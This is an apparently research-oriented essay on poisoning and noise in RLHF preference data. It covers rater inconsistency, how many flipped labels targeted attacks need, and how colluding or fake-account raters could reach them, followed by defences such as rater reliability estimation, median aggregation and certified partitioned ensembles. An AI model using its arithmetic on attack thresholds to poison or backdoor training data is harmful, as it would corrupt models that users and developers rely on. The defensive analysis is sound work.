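In HelpSteer2, three to five raters judged each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that they disagreed about which response was better in 24% of cases, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Two raters can disagree without either being careless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, and would then give the same labels if asked again.

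Asking the same person twice is therefore a better test of carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated and similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms, two data sets with rating scales that run from 0 or 1 to 100. In PRISM, a rater's two scores for nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where the matched prompts were less alike, the share was 36%. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, and the researchers suspect careless reading in the first case.

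The researchers classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave very different scores to an identical item, and attributed only four to failures of the rating process, such as inattention. In 25 cases they thought the rater had no real opinion, and in 14 that the rater had built an opinion on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. Inconsistency also persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and personal traits explained almost none of it, so a developer can't easily screen for it in advance.

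In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If careless labels lean one way like this, they are not random flips.

The excluded raters were not necessarily wrong. A rater who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so the measure may favour people who use the end of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Their data are also scores, and a 15-point change in one score may not reverse a preference between two responses.

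### Swapped choices that raters did not notice

Wu's experiment also tested whether people notice when someone else changes their choice. After some of the comparisons, participants had to explain their choice. On four of the 20 comparisons, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected.

Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an explanation of how the name Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

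The participants had already made their choices when the swap took place, so the 91% is not a rate of wrong labels. The test was also hard to pass, because the page showed only one response, with nothing to compare it to, and a swap counted as noticed only if the participant explicitly objected. Nine participants who had not objected later described the swaps in a questionnaire.

The result does matter for tampering, such as the malware attacks that Wu and colleagues consider. If a developer tried to catch these attacks by showing raters their recorded choices and asking for reasons, most people in Wu's experiment would have defended the false label.

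### How much of a data set one rater can reach

An attacker could also become a rater. Wu and colleagues mention joining through Amazon Mechanical Turk, Prolific or an outsourcing company. But they and the other researchers who tested targeted flips changed labels directly in the data, so their experiments measure the damage from an attack but not how often real raters attempt one. Wu's study also doesn't estimate how common automated answers are, because it used a browser check and tests for unusual response patterns to keep them out.

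A small number of people can supply much of a data set. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, reports that about 30 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks. If 30 people had labelled all 160,800 training pairs in equal parts, each would have supplied 5,360 labels. Wu and colleagues' attack on a smaller data set needed only 90 labels.

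Raters rarely share work equally. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports that the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work in three large collections of image descriptions, questions and checks. If 70 raters label a preference data set and all do the same amount, four malicious raters control 5.7% of the labels. If the work is instead split as in those collections, 14 raters do 90% of it, and four malicious raters among them control about 26% of the labels.

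But raters can flip only the labels on pairs they receive, whereas the attackers in the experiments could search the whole data set for the most useful pairs. Raters therefore reach a much lower local flip rate. In the earlier example, 60 of 30,000 pairs concerned the target, and the attacker needed 31 flips for a majority. If the developer assigns pairs at random, raters with 5.7% of the labels receive on average 3.4 of those 60 pairs, and raters with 26% receive about 15. They would have to control more than half of all the labels to flip a majority by themselves.

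Honest errors lower that threshold. If the other raters are wrong on 25% of the target pairs, malicious raters who supply a third of the labels can bring the flip rate on those pairs to 50%.

Random assignment is therefore a useful defence against targeted flips, and it takes almost no effort. It is weaker where raters influence which pairs they see. The HH-RLHF workers compared responses within their own conversations with a language model, so a malicious worker could have kept returning to one subject. A developer who sends all medical questions to three doctors creates a similar risk. Random assignment also does little against broad aims, such as making answers longer. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so four raters with 26% of the labels could probably flip more than the 5% that RankPoison flipped for this purpose.

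### Repeated labelling as a vote among people

Developers can have several raters label each pair and use the majority's choice. The raters form an ensemble, and their errors can be independent, unlike those of reward models trained on the same labels.

The table gives the chance that a majority of five raters is wrong if each honest rater errs on 20% of pairs and malicious raters always choose the worse response.

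| Five raters of one pair | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| All honest, independent errors | 5.8% |
| All honest, half of each rater's errors common to all five | 11.0% |
| Four honest, one malicious | 18.1% |
| Three honest, two malicious | 48.8% |
| Two honest, three malicious | 100% |

In the second row, all five raters misjudge the same 10% of pairs, so adding more raters can't reduce the error below 10%. Shared tastes could cause such errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that raters' working conditions could too. If these conditions affect many raters in the same way, their errors become correlated and the extra labels add less information. The paper presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs testing.

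Two malicious raters among five make the majority label little more accurate than a coin toss, but only on pairs they both label. If four of 70 raters are malicious and the developer picks five at random for each pair, only 2.3% of pairs get two or more malicious raters. The majority is then wrong on 9.8% of all pairs, compared with 24.6% if one randomly chosen rater labels each pair. Repeated labelling with random assignment would therefore limit the damage from a small conspiracy quite well.

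Collecting several labels per pair is an expensive way to deal with random errors, though. An error rate of e multiplies the number of pairs needed by 1/(1 − 2e)². This factor is 2.8 at a 20% error rate and 1.3 at 5.8%, the rate after a majority vote of five such labels. Five labels per pair therefore roughly halve the number of pairs needed, but each pair costs five times as much to label. If new pairs are cheap, a developer who worries only about random errors should label more pairs once each. This may be why few public data sets have several labels per pair. The stronger reason to repeat labels is to compare raters.

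### Estimating each rater's reliability

In 1979, Dawid and Skene devised the classic method for estimating each rater's error rates. It starts with a guess at the right label for each item, such as the majority vote. It then counts how often each rater gave each label when the guess was, say, "A is better", which produces a table of error rates for that rater. It uses these tables to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

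For example, suppose the tables show that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first prefers response A and the other two prefer B, so B wins a majority vote. But if each response was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so A is the better response with a probability of 80%.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to preference pairs, with ties as a third possible answer. Its version, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, drops pairs it classifies as ties and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The weighting is mild, since a pair with a three-to-one vote among equally reliable raters still gets about two thirds of the weight of a pair with a unanimous vote.

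On MultiPref, a data set with 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, the average estimated reliability was 0.646. A rater's reliability is the chance of giving the right answer, averaged over three cases: response A is better, response B is better, or they tie. Guessing would score 0.33. The right answers are themselves estimated from the raters' labels, so a bias that the raters share would not show up in the figure. A few raters scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that most of them had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

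The method improved a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4. Just removing the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence achieved about half that gain, raising the score to 45.2%. With a Qwen2.5-7B model, the full method lowered the score slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. These raters were inconsistent in ordinary ways, so the results do not measure protection against an attack.

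*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a trust weight for each rater along with the reward model. The weight moves towards zero for a rater whose labels look random and becomes negative for one who consistently contradicts the model. A negative weight reverses the rater's labels, so even a malicious rater provides useful information. The danger is that the method could also reverse the labels of an honest minority whose different values lead them to contradict the model consistently.

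These methods work only if most raters are usually right. Otherwise, reversing every inferred answer, so that each rater's right answers become wrong and wrong answers become right, would explain the labels equally well. The methods also assume that raters' errors are independent, which colluding raters can exploit. Two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, while two colluders can agree on all of them, which may make the methods overestimate the colluders' accuracy.

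An attacker can also be reliable most of the time. If a rater who is normally right on 80% of pairs labels 300 of them and deliberately mislabels the six that concern the target, the rater's overall accuracy falls only to 78.4%. A single reliability score per rater hides this attack, as average test accuracy does in a reward model, because so few of the pairs concern the target.

*COBRA*, a framework that *SAFER* attributes to Haider and colleagues (2025), divides feedback from raters or other sources into a trusted and a suspicious group and measures how consistent each group is. It gives the trusted group more influence when that group agrees internally. In unstable conditions, it lets the group with the lower variance guide the result. On their demonstration page, the developers report that accuracy on conversational tasks with corrupted feedback rose from 48% to 73%, with models of up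 to 1.5 billion parameters.

The page does not describe the corruption, which matters a great deal here. Favouring the more consistent group makes sense against careless raters, whose answers should vary widely. But colluders who all give the same answer have no variance, so against them COBRA would have to depend on its "trusted anchors", sources that the developer already has reason to believe.

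*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves that if most feedback is hostile in certain contexts, no rule for combining the feedback can recover the truth without some outside source of this kind. A learner that can check some answers independently can learn whom to trust in each context. For preference labels, this suggests having trusted experts check samples from each sensitive subject. If 75% of the labels on a subject are wrong, experts who check 20 pairs would find about 15 wrong labels.

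### Raters who answer strategically

Some raters might misreport their preferences to influence the language model without wanting to damage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each want the model to follow their own preferences, while the developer wants to maximise the raters' average satisfaction. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by answering dishonestly.

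Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the model's behavior almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, a rater who disagrees strongly with all the others gains a large influence over the model by exaggerating a preference for a feature that nobody actually cares about. The proof covers the worst case for one existing method of combining diverse preferences, so it does not show that one dishonest rater would usually ruin an ordinary reward model.

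In the worst case, a method that completely prevents such manipulation (a strategyproof method) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. That is 20% with five raters and 1.4% with 70. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two outcomes. Both kinds of method serve almost everyone badly in some cases.

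The researchers therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It fits an ensemble of reward functions, one for each rater, and takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature. If four raters give a feature weights of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and a fifth pretends to give it 50, the mean is 10.9 but the median is 1.2. The method then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates that the data allow.

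The guarantee requires that each rater's comparisons cover the possible responses broadly and that the language model can adjust each feature independently. One term in the error bound is √(d/k), where d is the number of features and k is the number of raters. For LLaMA-2-7B, which has 4,096 features, that term falls below 1 only with more than 4,096 raters, ignoring constants. A group of 30 regular workers is far too small for the guarantee to be of much use.

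Taking the median can also discard honest raters' weights. If two of five raters give a feature a weight of 3 because they care about it, and the other three give it 0, the median is 0, so the method ignores the two just as it would ignore two dishonest raters.

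## What guarantees an ensemble trained on separate data can give

In a partitioned ensemble, each flipped label reaches only one member, whereas in bagging it reaches most of them. Simple counting therefore gives the number of flips a partitioned ensemble's vote can withstand. Researchers call this result a certificate, a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same whichever labels an attacker changed, up to a stated number. Its main advantage over defences tested only by experiment is that it holds for any method of attack, while later attacks have broken many of those defences.

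### One flip, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number that determines its part. It trains one classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. Changing one example affects one classifier, which at worst switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. A prediction is therefore safe while its lead exceeds twice the number of classifiers the attacker reaches. If 100 classifiers vote 80 to 20, the lead is 60, and an attacker who reaches 29 of them cannot change the result.

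If the rule that assigns examples to parts uses the label, a flip can move an example from one part to another and affect two ensemble members. Levine and Feizi therefore give a second version of their method for label flips, which assigns examples by their content alone. Many preference data sets store the preferred response first, so a flip swaps the two responses, and the rule would also have to ignore their order.

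The second version also lets all members safely share a network that learned to extract features from the images without labels, because an attacker who only flips labels leaves the images untouched. Each member then trains only a small classifier on its own labels. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The fifth column gives the number of flips at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

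| Members | Labels per member | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Flips tolerated | Accuracy of the vote without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 70.2% |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 44.5% |

With shared features, going from 50 members to 1,000 lowers the vote's accuracy by only two points and raises the number of flips it tolerates almost 16-fold. Without shared features, the members learn too little from their small parts of the data. This is encouraging for reward models, which nearly always start from a pretrained language model. The guarantee still holds only if the shared network never trained on labels that the attacker could have flipped. Llama2-7B-chat, for example, could not be the shared network in an ensemble meant to withstand flips in HH-RLHF, because its developers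 trained it on part of that dataset.

An ensemble can tolerate far more flipped labels on an easier task. Levine and Feizi used a specialised version to tell handwritten ones from sevens. It classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and would still do so after any 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels had been flipped. Presumably the images form two clear groups even without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which. Good and bad responses are unlikely to form such clear groups.

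### Small random samples

Bagging can have a certificate too, provided that its samples are small. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, start from the chance that a sample contains no altered example. If an attacker has altered r of n examples, a sample of k draws with replacement misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^k. Leaving out a tiny rounding term, the prediction is safe if

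2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)^k] < lead,

where the lead is the difference between the shares of members that vote for the two most popular classes. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, samples of 100 miss all of 100 altered examples 85% of the time, so a lead of 31 percentage points is enough. With 1,000 members trained on such samples, Jia and colleagues certified correct predictions for 91.1% of the test images.

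Ordinary bagging draws samples as large as the data set. A single altered example ends up in the training data of 63% of the members, so the left side of the inequality is 1.26, but no lead can exceed 1. Jia and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve on their formula without making assumptions about how the members learn. Ordinary bagging therefore has no guarantee of this kind against even one flip, though one flip will rarely do harm in practice.

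Their certificate covers the average over all the samples that could be drawn. They estimate this average from a limited number of trained members, so the certificate can be wrong, with a probability they set at 0.1%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, consider a harder case, in which the attacker knows exactly which examples went into which samples. They trained 20 members on a set of bank records, each on 5% of the data. With 35,211 training examples, some will land by chance in six or more of the 20 random samples, and two such examples can reach more than half of the members. The table shows how many of the 10,000 predictions were certain to stay the same.

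| Examples inserted or deleted | Random samples | Assignment by hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,449 | 9,718 |
| 2 | 0 | 9,209 |
| 5 | 0 | 4,930 |

Here, assignment by hash amounts to a partitioned ensemble, and its predictions were about as accurate as those of random sampling.

The same work introduces collective certificates. An ordinary certificate treats each prediction as if the attacker could use the whole budget on it alone, but a real attacker has to choose one set of changes for all predictions. Chen and colleagues compute how many predictions any one set can change. For a 20-member ensemble trained on electricity records, with a budget of four, this lowered the number of predictions at risk from 539 to 392. The improvement helps against an attacker who wants to degrade a reward model in general, but not against one interested in a single comparison, because the collective certificate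 for one prediction is the same as the ordinary one.

### Random forests on separate data

*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) applies the partitioned design to trees, training between 3 and 21 random forests on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. In the experiments, the attacker flips randomly chosen training labels. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test data.

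| Data set (training examples) | Flip rate | One forest | 3 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules (1,628) | 0% | 91.9% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
| | 30% | 75.8% | 80.2% | 84.5% |
| Spam emails (2,901) | 0% | 94.9% | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| | 30% | 84.1% | 87.6% | 90.1% |
| Android malware (11,607) | 0% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| | 30% | 82.8% | 91.4% | 96.5% |

With 30% of labels flipped, 21 forests were 6 to 14 points more accurate than one forest. But 21 forests are less accurate than one when the labels are right, and at low flip rates this loss can outweigh the benefit. On the emails with 10% of labels flipped, one forest reached 91.7% accuracy and 21 forests reached 90.5%.

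The counting argument cannot explain these gains, because at a 30% flip rate every forest trains on many flipped labels. A more likely explanation is that partitioning makes the ensemble use more examples for each prediction. Suppose each member copies the label of the closest example in its own part. One such classifier trained on all the data repeats a flip 30% of the time, and Breiman found that bagging such a classifier changes nothing. But 21 classifiers trained on separate parts copy from 21 different examples. If those examples all truly belong to the same class, the majority is wrong only 2.6% of the time. Partitioning then works much like using larger leaves, so a single forest with larger leaves would have been a useful comparison. Anisetti and colleagues did not test targeted flips.

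### What the arithmetic demands of preference data

The calculations below are illustrative, since nobody seems to have built such ensembles for reward models. The counting argument applies directly because a vote between two responses has two classes. In the attack on 30,000 safety comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or 90 labels, was enough. In the worst case, each flip affects a different member, so the winning response must lead by more than 180 votes. Even a unanimous ensemble would therefore need 181 members, each trained on about 166 preference pairs. If some members are wrong before any attack, the ensemble must be larger and each member's share of the data smaller.

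| Members that vote correctly without an attack | Members needed | Pairs per member |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 181 | 166 |
| 90% | 226 | 133 |
| 80% | 301 | 100 |
| 70% | 451 | 67 |
| 60% | 901 | 33 |

Each step down the table makes the next one more likely, because members with fewer pairs make more mistakes. Small random samples ease the requirement slightly, because several flips often fall into the same sample, whereas an attacker who knows how the data are partitioned can spread them across the parts. A sample of 100 pairs misses all 90 flips 74% of the time, so the certificate of Jia and colleagues holds if at least 76% of the members agree, compared with 80% for a partition into parts of the same size. However, the developer would have to train perhaps a thousand members to estimate the shares well.

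Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, suggest estimating how many members a data set can support by dividing its size by the number of examples one model needs to learn the task. For reward models, Shen and colleagues needed at least 10% of HH-RLHF, about 16,000 pairs, to come within 5% of the best accuracy. HH-RLHF would therefore support ten members, and if all ten agree, four flipped labels cannot change the majority vote. A developer who accepts weaker members can have more of them, and results on CIFAR-10 show that this can help when the shared features are good. It is not known whether it would help with preference data.

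A better ensemble design may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n altered examples in a data set of N. An ensemble trained on separate partitions already reaches this limit to within a constant factor, if its models learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, better protection has to come from more data or from models that learn from fewer comparisons.

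Training members on separate data also limits the influence of correct labels, which is a problem when the right answer depends on a few pairs. In the earlier example, 60 of the 30,000 pairs concerned the target and the attacker flipped 45 of them. With 181 members, those flips affect at most 45 votes, so the other members win by at least 136 to 45 if they judge the target correctly from what they learned elsewhere. But at least 121 members have never seen a pair about the target. If the 60 pairs were all correct and recorded an exception that no general rule would suggest, most members would miss it and outvote those that learned it.

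### One member for each rater

A developer can also divide the data by rater, so that each member learns from one person's labels. The budget is then the number of malicious raters, however many labels each flips. With 70 raters and 70 members, four malicious raters can change four votes. A 40 to 30 majority would shrink to 36 to 34 at worst, but a 39 to 31 majority could become a tie.

This arrangement removes some of the attacker's options. A rater who does a quarter of the work still has one vote in 70, and a rater who is reliable except on one subject can change only one vote on that subject. But the members would be trained on very uneven amounts of data. If 14 raters do 90% of the work on 30,000 pairs, they supply about 1,900 pairs each and the other 56 raters about 54 each, yet all their votes count the same. The guarantee also applies to accounts, not people, so someone who opens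 many fake accounts gets many members. Ten extra members voting for the losing side would tie a vote of 40 to 30.

Like a median of raters' weights, the vote also overrides honest minorities. A 40 to 30 result doesn't reflect the views of the 30 raters who were outvoted. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble built to represent minorities instead. It has eight reward models started from Llama-3-8B, and the share of models that prefer a response should match the share of people who do. If 40% of people prefer response B, a single model that always picks the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 on that pair, while eight models that split five to three have an error of less than 0.001. In the experiments, the eight models matched people's votes better than any single deterministic reward model could, and they ranked responses in distinctly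 different ways. But an ensemble that reproduces the preferences of a 40% minority will also reproduce those of an attacker who controls 40% of the labels on some subject, so the developer has to decide whether to represent or outvote a small group of dissenting labels.

### The cost of many members

Compared with a single model, a partitioned ensemble usually adds more computation when it is run than when it is trained. The members together see each training example as often as a single model would, but every member must process each new input. Wang and Feizi reduced the computation by making each network narrower as the number of members grew. On 1.28 million small photographs, 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. The ensemble still took about eight times as long to classify the test images (119 seconds against 15).

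A developer cannot shrink a pretrained language model in this way, but could instead compute one embedding per response and give each ensemble member its own weights on it. With 4,096 numbers in the embedding, 181 members would need about 740,000 multiplications per response, which is negligible next to running the language model. Each member would have far more weights than preference pairs to learn them from, so it would need strong regularisation.

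A certificate also gives no protection against errors that the members share through the pretrained model. It guarantees only that the result would have been the same without the flips, not that it is right. If all 181 members wrongly prefer the longer answer, the vote is unanimous and gets the strongest possible certificate.

### Members that give scores

Certificates apply to votes, but reward models produce scores, and the rule for combining scores determines how many corrupted members an ensemble can withstand. The next table shows how many of 21 members an attacker must control to push a response's combined score arbitrarily high or low, assuming each member's scores are unbounded.

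| Rule | To raise the score without limit | To lower the score without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 11 | 11 |
| Minimum | 21 | 1 |
| Variance-penalised mean | 21 | 1 |

In an ensemble of 21 members, one corrupted member that adds 210 to its score for a response raises the mean by 10. If fewer than half of the members are corrupted, the median stays within the range of the uncorrupted members' scores. It can still move within that range, so ten corrupted members can raise it to the highest of those scores.

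The two cautious rules protect against attacks that promote a response, but they let a single member demote one. Under the minimum, a member can demote any response by giving it a low enough score. Under the variance-penalised mean, a score that is far too low or far too high can demote a response, since both increase the variance. An attacker can therefore promote a response by demoting its competitors.

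A single flip rarely gives an attacker control over a member's score, because the Bradley-Terry loss limits how much one pair can affect training. But an attacker who knows how the data are divided could use all the flips on one member's part. If the ensemble averages its members' scores, that may work better than spreading the flips out. A simple remedy is to cap each member's reward margin at, say, 1 in either direction. With 21 members, one member can then change the average margin by at most 2/21, and the average has the same kind of guarantee as a vote.

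Like the minimum, the median needs the ensemble members to score on a common scale, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the members' zero points can differ from prompt to prompt. The invented scores below show why this is a problem.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Response B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Two of the three members prefer A, but B has the higher median score only because the third member's scale happens to lie between the other two. Taking the median of the reward margins (1, 1 and −1) avoids this and gives the same winner as a vote. Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty on the scores also helps, though it may not constrain a corrupted member. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the classic results on honest reporting under median rules do not automatically apply here. With many features, uncertain estimates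 and a language model optimised against the result, raters may be able to manipulate a median.

Majority votes on pairs of responses can form a cycle. If three members rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so best-of-n selection has no winner. The developer could instead let each member vote for its favourite among all n responses, which is an ordinary vote with n classes and has the usual certificate. But this spreads the votes over more options, which can leave the winner with a small lead. If 21 members split 8 to 5 between the two leading responses and spread the rest, the lead is 3, and the result is certain to survive only one flip. A run-off, in which all members choose between the two leading responses, can improve the guarantee.

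Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, which could be the share of ensemble members that prefer a response to a fixed reference response. Each corrupted member would change this reward by at most 1/21. That is a small change for one response, but training would steer the language model towards the responses with the weakest guarantees. A figure such as "90% of comparisons certified" is therefore less reassuring for a reward model than for a classifier.

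### The closest thing to a direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested targeted flips on a bagged or partitioned reward model. The closest work is *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026). They split HH-RLHF into 20 parts and trained a language model on each part with DPO, so there were no separate reward models. The 20 language models write a response together by voting on each token.

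The table gives their certificates for the first token of a response, with Gemma2-2B as the base model. The budget is the number of preference pairs that the attacker may alter in any way.

| Budget | Token cannot change, simple vote | Token cannot change, run-off | Attacker cannot force a chosen harmful token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| 9 | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% |

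The last column reflects the paper's main idea that, because many changes to a response are harmless, it can be enough to prove that the attacker cannot cause one particular bad output. When the attacker also had to succeed on many prompts at once with the same budget of nine, the figure rose to 95.5%. Like other collective certificates, this does not help someone who worries about a single prompt.

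An ensemble of 20 members can tolerate at most nine changed pairs, which is only 0.006% of the training set if the parts together make up the whole set. The successful attack on a smaller set of safety comparisons used 90 pairs. Ghitu and Wicker got much larger guarantees in another experiment, where 500 members each learned from 100 examples which software tool to call. Half of the test cases were certified against at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data. A preference data set would need a guarantee of about that size, but choosing a tool is a narrower task than judging responses, and the ensemble was right only 67% of the time. It also took 150 seconds to answer on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

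Partitioning also reduced the success of a real attack, which altered 10% of the preference data so that the language model would bring up a particular subject, such as Tesla or immigration. The attack's success rate fell in all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature. The largest drop was from 48.9% to 5.7%.

This is the best experimental evidence that partitioning helps with preference data, but why it helped is unclear. With 10% of the pairs altered, every member trained on altered pairs, so the certificate did not apply. Voting alone may explain much of the effect. If each of 20 members brought up the subject 40% of the time, independently of the others, more than half would do so together only about 13% of the time. A seed ensemble of 20 models trained on all the data might show a similar drop, but Ghitu and Wicker compared their ensemble only with a single model.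 The attack also planted new content in the data rather than flipping existing labels.

### Guarantees without separate data

Work on corruption-robust offline RLHF, where the comparisons are collected in advance, instead limits how much corrupted data can change the trained model as a whole. It does not guarantee that the result of any particular comparison stays the same. For example, Yang and colleagues propose a defence that removes the K pairs that could do the most damage. For DPO with fixed features, they bound the distance between the model trained on attacked data and the one that ordinary DPO would have learned from correct labels. The bound holds for any choice of up to K flips and any length of training.

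The bound adds two errors, one from the flips that survive the removal and one from the correct information that the removal discards. In its explicit form, this bound on the gradient is never lower than the simple bound for ordinary DPO with no defence. For example, if all pairs could do equal damage, flipping 90 of 30,000 labels without the defence would shift the average gradient by at most 0.3% of the shift one flip causes in its own pair's gradient, while the explicit bound with the defence is 0.9%. Removing pairs therefore improves the guarantee only if the remaining pairs give nearly the same average gradient as the full data, which depends on the data set. Even a small drift of the whole model can reverse the scores of one target if the attacker concentrates the flips there.

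All the guarantees so far assume that the honest data stay the same whatever the attacker does. But developers often collect preferences in rounds, and an attacker can watch the model change and adjust the attack. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives a certificate for this case. It assumes that each new training example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, and that the attacker knows the current state of the model. The proof assigns a number λ to every possible state. At each step it adds the harm done in the current state to the expected change in λ, and it finds the largest value this sum can reach under any attack. Over a long run the changes in λ cancel out, so the average harm cannot exceed that value.

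Bose and colleagues tested the certificate on reward learning with HelpSteer, using a linear model on features from BERT, an older language model. They found that a poor choice of learning rate and regularisation made the reward model far more vulnerable, and that the certificate can guide a better choice. The reward model learned from scores for single responses instead of preference pairs, and they did not use an ensemble. A partitioned ensemble would have trouble when labels are collected over several rounds, because a flip in one round changes what the language model writes and therefore which pairs raters compare in the next. One flipped label can eventually affect every member through those pairs.
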